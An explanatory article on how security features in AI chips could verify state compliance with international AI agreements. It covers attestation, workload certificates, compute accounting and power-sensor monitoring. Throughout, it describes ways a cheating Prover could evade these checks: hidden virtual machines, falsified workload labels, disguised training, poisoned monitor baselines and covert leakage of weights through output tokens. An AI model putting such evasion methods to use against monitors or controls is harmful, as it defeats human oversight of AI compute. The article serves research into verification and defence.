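# Verifying compliance with international AI rules using security features built into AI chips

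## What the chips would have to prove, and the security features they would use

On-chip verification is a research proposal for checking whether states comply with international rules on artificial intelligence. Security features inside AI chips would record what the chips ran and sign the record, and an inspecting party would check the record without seeing the models or data. The scheme builds on features that chip makers already sell to companies that want to keep their data private.

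Suppose two rival states both fear that careless AI development will help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. If only one restrains its AI development, it weakens its own industry and still faces the danger from the other's systems. As in earlier arms control, each will therefore want evidence that the other is showing restraint too. The most direct evidence is the rival's model, but neither state is likely to hand its model over, because anyone who copies the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, effectively has a working copy. Testing the rival's public products from outside would miss any system used only internally, and a dishonest developer might recognise the inspector's queries and route them to a safer model.

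*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in some detail how states might get around this. The paper, written for RAND, an American research institute, draws on a literature review and 18 interviews with specialists in fields from computer security to international relations. In its terms, the Prover is the state or company that must show it has kept the rules, and the Verifier is the state or international body that checks. Both kinds of Verifier have precedents in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects as a third party.

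The paper covers only large-scale computing, defined as thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Developing a model near the frontier takes about that much, and a lower threshold would push inspectors towards small clusters and consumer hardware. The paper acknowledges that this leaves a gap, because a frontier model might do harm even when run on a small scale. It also considers only rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data or code, and it leaves open whether a given rule would make anyone safer.

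Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could verify compliance by itself if fully built. Security features in the chips would log what the chips do. Network taps would sample the data passing between chips, so that the Verifier could compare it with what the Prover has declared. Analog sensors would measure quantities such as power draw, from which the Verifier could estimate how much computing took place. Whistleblower programmes would give employees a protected way to report violations. Interviewers would question staff who might reveal a violation unintentionally. National intelligence agencies would look for evidence with or without the Prover's cooperation. The chip layer gives the most direct view of the computation, because the other layers must infer it from outside, but Baker and colleagues think it also has the hardest security problems.

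### Four ways to break one rule

An international rule might bar developers from widely deploying a powerful model until it has passed a test of how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The Prover first files a Declaration, a confidential report of which large chip clusters it owns and what it ran on them. The Prover can cheat at four points, and the RAND framework has a subgoal for each.

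Subgoal 1.A is to verify that declared workloads (computing jobs such as a training run or a month of serving users) took place as declared. The Prover could submit a false Declaration, for example by reporting that a model that passed the test answered users' questions throughout March when a more capable, untested version did.

The Prover may also break the rules while making a true Declaration. In this case, it openly reports the deployment and hopes that nobody notices the missing weapons test. Under subgoal 1.B, the Verifier checks that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. Here, that means running the test or confirming its result. This check depends on the previous one, because even a perfect score isn't evidence of compliance if users are talking to some other model.

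The Prover might also leave things out of the Declaration. It might describe one deployment accurately while using a third of the same cluster to serve the untested model, so subgoal 2.A is to verify that no large undeclared workloads ran on known clusters. Or it might omit an entire cluster, hidden in a back room of a known data centre or at a site the Verifier has never heard of, and subgoal 2.B is to rule this out. If all four claims hold, the Prover cannot have committed a large violation, because the Verifier knows every large cluster, the Declaration covers everything large that ran there, the Declaration is true, and everything it describes is within the rules.

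A Prover needs only one opening, however. A rational cheat will choose the subgoal at which the Verifier is least likely to notice, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the smallest of the four separate chances:

P(detection) ≈ min(p₁ₐ, p₁ᵦ, p₂ₐ, p₂ᵦ)

Suppose the Verifier would catch 95% of violations at three of the subgoals but only 20% of hidden clusters. The whole regime would then catch about 20%, and raising the 95% to 99% would not help. This estimate is approximate, partly because it ignores cost. A secret data centre costs much more than a false entry in a report, so a Prover might accept a higher risk of exposure to avoid building one. The estimate also ignores Provers who split a violation into pieces, each too small to count under any subgoal. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this with a margin, such as halving the size threshold for each subgoal.

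The weakest-link argument matters for chips because their security features support some of the four subgoals better than others. A chip could sign a workload certificate, which records the code, model and data that produced a result. These certificates could supply evidence for subgoals 1.A, 1.B and 2.A. But the Verifier would not receive certificates from a cluster it does not know about, so subgoal 2.B needs something more, such as compliance-locked chips, which refuse or slow any work that has not been shown to follow the rules.

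### From power-on to a signed result

The Prover houses and controls the chips, so the Verifier's reason to believe what the chips report has to come from something built into them. The white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2023; updated August 2025) describes how this works in the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells for AI.

NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (July 2026), the hardware never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host computer. The key is part of the chip's root of trust, the small part that its other security guarantees depend on.

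When the chip powers on, it goes through secure boot. The root of trust checks the digital signature on the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, and lets it run only if NVIDIA signed it. Hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset. The host computer starts up in a similar way. From the bootloader up to the operating system and its drivers, each approved program checks the signature on the next one before passing control to it. A failed check halts startup or disables the driver that failed it.

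Secure boot keeps unapproved software off the chip, but a remote inspector needs attestation to confirm this. During startup, the chip computes hashes of its firmware and important settings. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data is altered. The chip signs the hashes with its key, and the signed list is the attestation. The recipient checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the hashes with the manufacturer's reference values. A match shows which software this particular chip loaded, and in what configuration.

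Confidential Computing combines attestation with isolation. It runs a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor, usually encrypted, that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. NVIDIA's version extends the TEE across the GPU and a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD central processor (CPU). The two processors agree on a secret key and encrypt the traffic between them, and the GPU accepts programs only after its attestation has passed. In NVIDIA's design for running other firms' models, a key service then releases the model's decryption key, and only into protected memory.

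A treaty could use this for the weapons test. The Verifier wants to hide its questions, because a Prover who knew them could prepare the model for them, and the Prover wants to hide the weights. Both sides read and approve the code of a testing program in advance. The Prover encrypts the weights, the Verifier encrypts the questions, and each gives access only to that program on specified hardware. The program puts the questions to the model and produces a signed "pass" or "fail". A result that short can carry almost no stolen information, and the program can also stop the Verifier's test from reading individual weights. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has run a pilot of confidential evaluations with the AI developer Anthropic and with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. NVIDIA has published a reference design for a similar commercial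 arrangement, in which a model's maker keeps sole control of the weights on a customer's premises, while the customer controls the inputs and where the outputs go.

Baker and colleagues require secure boot but not Confidential Computing, useful as it is. System software, meaning the firmware and operating system, governs everything a chip does, so a Verifier who can be sure that the approved system software is running can have that software do the logging. Secure boot must be at least tamper-evident, so that nobody can disable or undermine it without leaving traces, and the chip must hold a private key that the Prover cannot read or overwrite unnoticed. Switching secure boot off counts as tampering, and this is a real concern because hardware often comes with that option. The Verifier would also have to inspect a random sample of chips for traces of tampering.

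Confidential Computing is not essential because the parties can analyse the signed logs on a separate small cluster that both of them guard. Tamper-proof hardware, which prevents tampering rather than just revealing it, is also helpful but not essential for most purposes. It is essential for compliance-locked chips, because no inspector will check a chip in a hidden data centre for signs of tampering.

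The chip's vendor currently decides which system software counts as approved. A Verifier that distrusts the vendor would want to make that decision itself, a further change that would be as much political as technical. According to the RAND paper, it may be feasible to transfer this authority by revoking the vendor's keys.

### What current chips offer

NVIDIA brought Confidential Computing to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, whose best-known chip is the H100. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), earlier versions of the technology protected only the CPU, while more computation was moving to the GPU.

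The policy literature is out of date on how many GPUs the protection can cover at once. In April 2026, Ansari (2026) wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that GPU Confidential Computing does not yet support jobs that run on several GPUs, relying on a 2024 proposal by other researchers. But NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*, an index of its technical posts, dates the general release of multi-GPU protection to 23 April 2025. That release put eight Hopper GPUs and four switches inside one protected virtual machine. It did not encrypt the links between the GPUs, and a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, under the heading *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, concedes that a physical attack could expose the data there. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts those links, again for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA advertises a single security domain for all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in its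 newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which is in full production.

However, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which lists the hardware validated for one common way of deploying Confidential Computing, includes eight-GPU systems but no rack-scale one. In the abstract of a June 2026 talk, the NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) mention a solution that spans several machines, but they also describe the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. An attacker might substitute one component for another, or relay a genuine chip's answers on behalf of a different chip. A treaty would also have to deal with systems much larger than a rack, since a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would fill about 139 racks. Ansari's broader conclusion, that TEEs on AI chips still require research and development before they can be used to verify a treaty, holds despite the correction.

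Confidential mode also slows the chips somewhat, though estimates differ. NVIDIA lost 1–7.5% of throughput when it served a large open-weight language model on eight-GPU Blackwell hardware. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports losses of 13–27% on Blackwell systems, mainly from the encrypted path between CPU and GPU; computation on the GPU barely slowed. NVIDIA's test used serving software with fixes aimed at that path, which may explain part of the difference. Most such measurements concern serving models, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Khan, Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also covers training inside a TEE. A treaty that used Confidential Computing only for compliance tests would slow only those tests.

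Any agreement that included China would have to cover chips from makers other than NVIDIA. Citing sources from 2021 to 2024, Baker and colleagues list NVIDIA, Huawei, Google and the British firm Graphcore as companies that had implemented or announced some version of Confidential Computing.

NVIDIA's security features address a different threat from the one the Verifier faces. NVIDIA's customers want protection from the company that hosts their data, and the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur places sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Under a treaty, the Prover owns the chips and may have access to a state's laboratories, and researchers have broken commercial features of this kind before. NVIDIA also describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. That may be enough for the weapons test, where only the program both sides approved needs to run. It is not enough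 for subgoals 1.A and 2.A, because the Prover spends months loading its own code onto the chips after startup, and the Verifier needs to know what that code did.

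## How a chip would record and certify what it ran

Baker and colleagues propose keeping the approved system software active while a chip is in use, so that the software can check each workload as it runs and sign a record of it. Their outline covers subgoals 1.A and 1.B step by step, but one step requires solving an open problem.

### Labels, checks and tests

When the Prover loads a job onto a cluster, it attaches a label in a fixed format, which serves as its Declaration for the job. The Prover states whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model to produce outputs). It also lists the places in memory, or the packets of data, that will hold the model's weights, the training data and the users' queries. The Prover doesn't need to describe the code separately, because whatever it loads onto the CPUs counts as the declared code.

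For subgoal 1.A, the system software compares the label with the code and data inside the chips as the job runs. Checking only what enters and leaves the cluster would not be enough. A training run normally outputs a file of weights, but a Prover could hide the weights inside a harmless-looking output, such as the results of a physics simulation. Training data may never enter the cluster, because a model can generate synthetic data there.

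If the label is accurate, the software can locate the weights, which makes subgoal 1.B manageable. The software can run the weapons test on those weights itself, or it can certify that the Prover's code ran the test and record the score.

All this assumes that every chip in the cluster runs the approved software. A Prover could wire in a few chips that don't, and use them to pass data around without logging it or to send unlogged instructions to a compliant chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip check that the chips it connects to have a certificate signed by the Verifier. The CPU in charge would also list every chip's identity in the final record.

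The checks could run in three places, and the choice affects what each side learns. If the system software runs them directly on the cluster, the Prover's data stay on its own machines and the Verifier receives only the outcome. But the Prover may be able to read the check and design a workload that passes it.

Under Confidential Computing, the Verifier can keep part of the check secret, such as the questions in the weapons test, and learns little beyond whether the check passed or failed.

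The chips could also sign a log of the relevant data for the Verifier to test later, either under Confidential Computing or on the jointly guarded "trusted cluster". The Verifier supplies and operates the cluster's machines. The Prover supervises their use and controls what leaves the room, if necessary by searching departing staff and using a Faraday cage to block radio signals. Those exit controls determine what the Verifier learns. A fixed test needs to release only a yes or no, but human auditors who design new tests as they go would have to see intermediate results. An AI auditor could design and run such tests instead, and the parties could wipe its memory afterwards.

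The Prover gives up more in this arrangement, because a log of its most valuable secrets goes to machines that the Verifier operates. The Verifier could store the material securely and examine it again when better methods exist, which might deter a Prover who knows that today's checks are weak.

### A certificate for one training run

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, define what a signed record of a training run should contain. Baker and colleagues' protocol would add the identities of the chips and the amount of computing. If a Prover declares that it trained a model on a licensed collection of text, the certificate might look like this:

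| Field | Content | What the Verifier can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Training" | Compare it with the Prover's label |
| Challenge | A fresh number supplied with the request | Rule out a copy of an old record |
| Model design | Hashes of the architecture and of the tokenizer, which cuts text into units | Confirm which kind of model the job started from |
| Settings | Hash of the training configuration | Confirm the settings if it later re-runs part of the job |
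| Training data | Hash of the text that the job read | Match it to a dataset submitted for inspection |
| Final weights | Hash of the finished model | Recognise the same model in later records |
| Software | Hash of the software image loaded at launch | Compare it with the approved version |
| GPU report | The GPU's own attestation | Confirm its firmware and security mode |
| Chips and time | Chip identities and GPU-hours | Add up the computing the Prover has declared |
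| Signature | Made with a key in the hardware | Confirm that the record is genuine and unaltered |

The certificate reveals neither the weights nor the text, because the sensitive entries are hashes. It is useful when compared with other records. The hash of the final weights should also appear in the certificate for the weapons test and in the certificates for the answers users received in March. If the hashes match, the model that users talked to is the one that passed the test.

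The training data are awkward to hash. A large dataset does not fit into a TEE's memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where the Prover could swap records after the chip has hashed them. Training also reads the records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would come out differently for each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record at the moment the job reads it, and multiply the results:

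H(D) = ∏ᵢ h(dᵢ ‖ i) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, h is a hash function, ‖ joins the record and its position before hashing, and q is a large prime. The product doesn't depend on the order of multiplication, so an honest run gives the same H(D) however it shuffles the data. If the Prover returns a different record from the one requested, the product changes.

### When the label is false

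A certificate can mislead even when every field in it is genuine. The signature proves which hardware produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the memory labelled "weights" held the weights used in the computation.

The first of the four research and infrastructure problems that Baker and colleagues list for the chip layer is the system software protocol. They assume that the Verifier can trust the system software, and that this software can read the chip's memory and its kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs. The protocol must establish what the workload's code does and where the model and data are, even if the Prover has disguised them. This is hard because weights, text and images are all stored in memory as arrays of numbers.

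A Prover might, for instance, train a model in a forbidden way and then encode the finished weights in the "training data" of a second, innocent-looking job. The code for that job would copy the weights from the data instead of computing them. The certificate would correctly list the second job's code, data and final weights, but its account of how the model was trained would be false. When serving users, a Prover could also run code that sends safety-related questions to a well-behaved model and everything else to the untested one.

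Baker and colleagues suggest looking for signs of honest work, beginning with the structure of the code. Nearly all AI training uses some form of gradient descent. The model makes predictions on a batch of data, a loss function scores the errors, and the program adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The Verifier could require the Prover to divide its code into parts that fit this pattern:

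gᵢ = ∇L(f(Wᵢ, Xᵢ))

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

In step i, the model f uses the weights Wᵢ to process the data Xᵢ. L is the loss, and the gradient gᵢ gives the direction of change. The update rule u turns the gradients so far into the next adjustment. Baker and colleagues would limit u to something like 10,000 characters of Python, far too little to hold a large model's weights. When re-running parts of the job, the Verifier would isolate each function from the others and could substitute its own gradient calculation to see whether the results agree.

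A job that copied weights into place would fail this check. But the Prover still writes f and L, and it could choose a loss that measures the distance to a model it has already trained. Gradient descent would then lead to that model, and the code would still have the required form. Baker and colleagues raise this attack as a hypothetical and think other checks might catch it, such as testing whether the model has memorised the data it saw most recently, as models normally do.

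The movement of data is another clue to whether the memory labelled "weights" really holds the weights. When many chips share a training run, each typically computes gradients from its own portion of the data. The chips then combine their results in an operation called all-reduce, so that they all apply the same update. Weights are involved in these operations throughout training and are the cluster's main output at the end, so the label would be suspect if the memory took no part in this traffic. However, the Prover's code generates the traffic and could presumably put a decoy through the same operations.

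Software could also check whether the data themselves look wrong, by comparing their word frequencies with those of ordinary text or by having an AI model read samples. The Prover could trace a sample to a public source, although someone may have planted a message in that source. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that code behaves in a certain way, would give firmer assurance, but it might severely restrict how engineers write their programs.

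Apart from formal verification, these checks only test for features that honest workloads usually have. A determined Prover can search for a program that has all of them and still cheats, and an honest developer who invents a new training method may fail the checks. Baker and colleagues point out, in discussing the re-running of sampled work, that the Verifier only has to show that the code did not misbehave often on the inputs it received, not that it could never misbehave. This is easier than finding every hidden backdoor in a program.

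### Settings missing from the launch record

The hash in the "software" field covers what the machine loaded at launch, but it can miss settings that change how that software behaves. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, uses the term "measurement completeness" for the requirement that the launch record cover every component that influences how the model runs. She suspects that gaps in coverage are the most likely way for such schemes to fail, since an adversary can exploit them without breaking any cryptography.

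WhatsApp's private AI system had gaps of this kind before its launch. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, built the system to summarise users' encrypted messages inside TEEs, where Meta should be unable to read them. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the machine loaded a settings file after hashing its software. One possible setting, LD_PRELOAD, makes a program load extra code when it starts. A malicious insider could have used it to add code that copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have passed.

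The launch record also left out the tables an operating system uses to identify the hardware present. An attacker could have used false tables to invent a device and give it access to protected memory. The security firm Trail of Bits lists 28 issues in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly before release, and deliberately left eight minor ones unfixed. It now rejects dangerous settings and checks the signatures on the hardware tables. Trail of Bits considers the flaws implementation errors that do not discredit TEEs in general, but expects other deployments to repeat them.

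Meta wanted its auditors to find these gaps, but a Prover who means to cheat would want to find them first and keep them secret. Even a complete launch record can go out of date, because someone who takes over the operating system during a run can swap files or change settings. Gloria Z describes a partial remedy from the company Tinfoil, in which a small boot program enforces a configuration file and the launch record covers both.

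A model's hash can also be incomplete. Two models that behave differently could share a hash if the hashing rules do not fix the order of the weights, or if the software takes the hash before it finishes converting the weights for use.

### What researchers have built

Attested evaluation has advanced further than attested training. In a 2024 pilot, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined used a protected H100 on Microsoft's cloud. In place of a secret model and secret test data, they used GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and computing the result took 71 seconds, and the partners spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The pilot did not hide the model's architecture, which a real developer would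 want to protect.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link the test to later use. A TEE runs the audit and publishes a signed result. When someone uses the model, another TEE checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and attaches an attestation to each answer. In a treaty, this would show that the model people are using is the one that underwent the weapons test.

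Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into a CPU-based TEE. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 for an uncompressed version on an unprotected GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Most of that multiple came from using CPUs, since the same work on a CPU without the TEE cost $2.61. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, and the uncompressed one 58.9%. They expect a version on protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps fivefold.

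They also note that the parties could repeat an audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each side could rely on the one it trusts. This might suit rival states, but a flaw in any one TEE would be enough to leak the model.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The research institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used unpublished prompts to evaluate Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in protected GPUs on Google's cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. Google owned both the model and the data centre, as a Prover would. The procedure is close to what the weapons test needs, but the model was lightweight and no hostile state controlled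 the hardware.

For training, the oldest of these prototypes is AICert, an open-source tool released in 2023 by the start-up Mithril Security. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a component that stores keys and measures a computer's software, to sign a record that ties a model to its code and data. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* explains that such a record is useful because retraining a model to check its origin is expensive and does not reproduce it exactly. But Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* limits the proof of concept to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Users must also trust AICert's own software and the cloud company that provides a virtual version of the module, according to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*.

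Chantasantitam and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch and produced a record with most of the fields in the table above. Training took about seven hours on an Intel CPU with a TEE and one H100. Hashing and attestation took up 0.014% of that time when the dataset fitted into protected memory and 5.61% when it stayed on disk. For fine-tuning models of up to 8 billion parameters, the figure was at most 2.27%. These percentages exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, because the comparison runs also took place inside one.

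The low overhead is encouraging, but a cluster of 10,000 GPUs running for three months would use about 21.6 million GPU-hours, roughly three million times as much as this experiment. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work. Each machine could certify its own share of the data, and the hashes would multiply together, but they have not yet worked out how to handle a machine that an attacker has corrupted.

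Their system also avoids the problem of disguised weights. The approved software loads the model and runs the training, so the weights are in a known place. At a frontier developer, however, the system software would have to find the weights used by training code that the developer writes itself, changes often and keeps secret.

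## How missing records and hidden chips would be caught

A Prover can break the agreement without forging anything by certifying 99 jobs accurately and leaving out the hundredth. Gloria Z explains that the isolation that protects secrets in Confidential Computing also makes such omissions easier. An attestation covers one protected virtual machine. The hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones, could start a second virtual machine beside it, with a different model and no monitoring. Because the two are isolated from each other, the first machine's attestation would not reveal the second.

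Even a small omission from the records can hide a large amount of computation over time. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the operator diverts 1% of that capacity, or 10¹⁷ operations a second. The hidden work would take 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days, to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit.

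### Four remedies for missing certificates

Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to meet subgoal 2.A, and a Verifier could combine them. One is for each chip to keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued or started. The count must only go up, which a designer could ensure by having the chip burn tiny fuses one after another. If the signed count is 412 and the Prover has handed over 409 certificates, three are missing. This check assumes that the Prover cannot reset the counter and that the chip runs approved firmware whenever it is working, because other software could run jobs without raising the count. A second hardware counter could record such use by counting the clock cycles the chip runs without approved firmware.

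Another remedy uses ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. A chip that has stayed on since the last inspection still holds its certificates. To check that it has stayed on, the Verifier could give the chip a password at startup and ask for it back later. This remedy assumes the power is never interrupted, but a routine restart would also erase an honest Prover's records.

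Under offline licensing, chips send in their certificates at regular intervals and lose some of their functions if no confirmation arrives in time. A Prover that withholds certificates therefore loses some use of its chips, provided it cannot bypass the limit.

Compute accounting works without special memory or a lock. Each certificate records how much computing its job used, and the Verifier checks that the declared jobs account for all the computing the known chips could have done. For this, the Verifier must know how many chips there are, which depends on subgoal 2.B, and how long they ran.

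### Adding up the hours

Suppose, with figures chosen purely for illustration, that a Prover has 10,000 chips and says they ran continuously for 30 days:

10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million chip-hours

If the certificates cover 7.0 million, then 0.2 million chip-hours are missing, or 2.8% of the total. About 278 chips working all month would use that much. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could have performed at most:

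200,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

Whether this gap matters depends on the rule. It is 72% of the threshold in MIRI's treaty, so a second month like it would put the Prover over. But it is far below what Baker and colleagues have in mind, which is thousands of chips running for several months. The gap may also have an innocent cause, such as breakdowns or maintenance. A Prover could also cheat without leaving a gap, by secretly running its chips faster than their rated speed to fit extra work into hours that appear fully accounted for.

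The 7.0 million certified hours need checking as well, since a Prover could declare a job that is slower than it needs to be and use the slack. Baker and colleagues give a formula for this, which they devised for Verifiers who rely on outside sensors:

hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose all the certified hours belong to one training run of 10²⁵ operations. A well-run cluster at 50% utilisation, a common figure for training, would need only about 5.6 million hours. The other 1.4 million could be hidden work or poor engineering, and this gap is seven times as large as the one in the certificates. A Verifier who assumes high utilisation leaves less room for cheating but falsely accuses more developers. Baker and colleagues suggest helping those developers reach the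 assumed utilisation, perhaps with compensation, although this would mean transferring technology to a rival.

### Measurements from outside the chip

If the chips' own records are false, the accounts will still balance, but independent measurements could expose the false records. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) classifies workloads using nine counters built into NVIDIA GPUs, such as temperature and memory use. Reading these counters adds little overhead, but the Prover's software reports them and could replay old readings, so other researchers have tested sensors that a Verifier could own.

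Power draw looks like the obvious check on total computing, because every operation costs energy. However, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that it limits hidden work only weakly. The energy per operation depends on choices the Prover makes, including the format of the numbers and even their values. On an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A Prover can run its declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on something else, and the total will still look like that of an honest but expensive run. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The smaller of these two limits applies:

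β = min[ h(r₁ − r₀)/r + b, (1 − h)γ ]

Here β is the largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. The declared work uses a share h of that capacity, and its energy per operation lies between r₀ and r₁. Each hidden operation uses energy r. The term b allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws when idle, and γ is the speed advantage of the hidden work's number format.

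For declared work in 16-bit numbers and hidden work in 8-bit numbers, the measurements gave r₀ = 1.10, r₁ = 2.19 and r = 0.51 picojoules, with b about 0.26 and γ = 2. In the worst case, when declared work fills 42% of capacity, β is 1.16, so the meter could not rule out hidden operations equal to 1.16 times what the chip could perform in the declared format over the whole period. Real schedules may never reach this ceiling, but one designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41 of that capacity. With the tightest restrictions, which include letting the Verifier re-run the declared work under known conditions, the ceiling falls to 0.059. For the illustrative cluster, that would still be about 425,000 chip-hours at full speed, twice the gap in the certificates.

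Sensors are better at recognising what kind of work is running. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28–69%. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had been given examples of the other three but not of that one. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, which makes small updates to a few added weights between periods of inference, it caught 48–88%. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%.

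A Prover might invent a disguise that nobody has tested. To detect such disguises without having to anticipate them, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) fits a model only to recordings of permitted work and flags anything that looks different. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing hidden training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the chip was generating text and 0.1% of idle windows. Run as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

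But the Verifier has to make the reference recordings on the Prover's own chip. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all the training in one of the test runs. It raised no extra false alarms that might have revealed the problem.

A single power meter for a whole building would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from the rhythm in power use as thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these disguised runs, with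 a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93–267%.

These error rates come from single GPUs or simulated data centres, and all of them are for detecting hidden training. A Prover secretly serving a model that was never put through the weapons test would presumably be harder to spot, because therule-breaking inference would be hidden among other inference.

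Network traffic might help with that case, because answers to users have to leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes devices that hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. The Verifier would keep the hashes and later demand the data behind a random sample of them. A separate secure facility would then check that data by repeating the computation. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

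Cankaya and colleagues have yet to test the design on hardware, so it has no measured error rate. They estimate that a Prover could smuggle out about 0.1 bits in each token of output by exploiting the small differences tolerated between repeated runs of a model. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes every run exactly repeatable would largely close this channel. Even then, the devices would stop results from leaving but would not directly reveal the secret work inside.

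### Chips the Verifier does not know about

None of this helps with an undeclared cluster. For that case, Baker and colleagues propose compliance-locked chips. The lock could consist entirely of automatic checks inside the chip. A less ambitious version combines workload certificates with offline licensing.

In that version, the chip has an allowance of time or operations. Before the allowance runs out, the chip produces a new random number, which the owner sends to the licensing body with the latest certificates. If the certificates are in order, the licensing body signs a new licence containing the number. The chip checks the signature against a built-in key and renews the allowance. The owner can bring the licence to the chip on a storage device, so the chip never needs an internet connection. If the licence lapses, the chip might slow to 1% of its normal performance.

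A treaty with a threshold as low as MIRI's would need chips that stop almost completely, because a hidden cluster could reach it even with chips throttled to 1% of their normal speed. A cluster of 10,000 throttled chips would have the computing power of 100 normal ones. If a normal chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster would reach the threshold in 116 days, the same time as the diverted 1% in Gloria Z's example.

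A determined owner will try to cut out the part of the chip that checks the licence. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads this function across thousands of small security blocks. Each block checks licences, counts down its own allowance and controls some circuitry that the chip needs. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an NVIDIA H100. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks, although none of them has a protective enclosure.

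The other main design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All instructions and data pass through this processor, which can count operations and block those that break the rules. One enclosure is easier to harden than 10,000 blocks, but a single successful attack defeats it. Nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip. Baker and colleagues also discuss versions that only log network traffic, some of which might fit existing servers. Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to spread widely enough.

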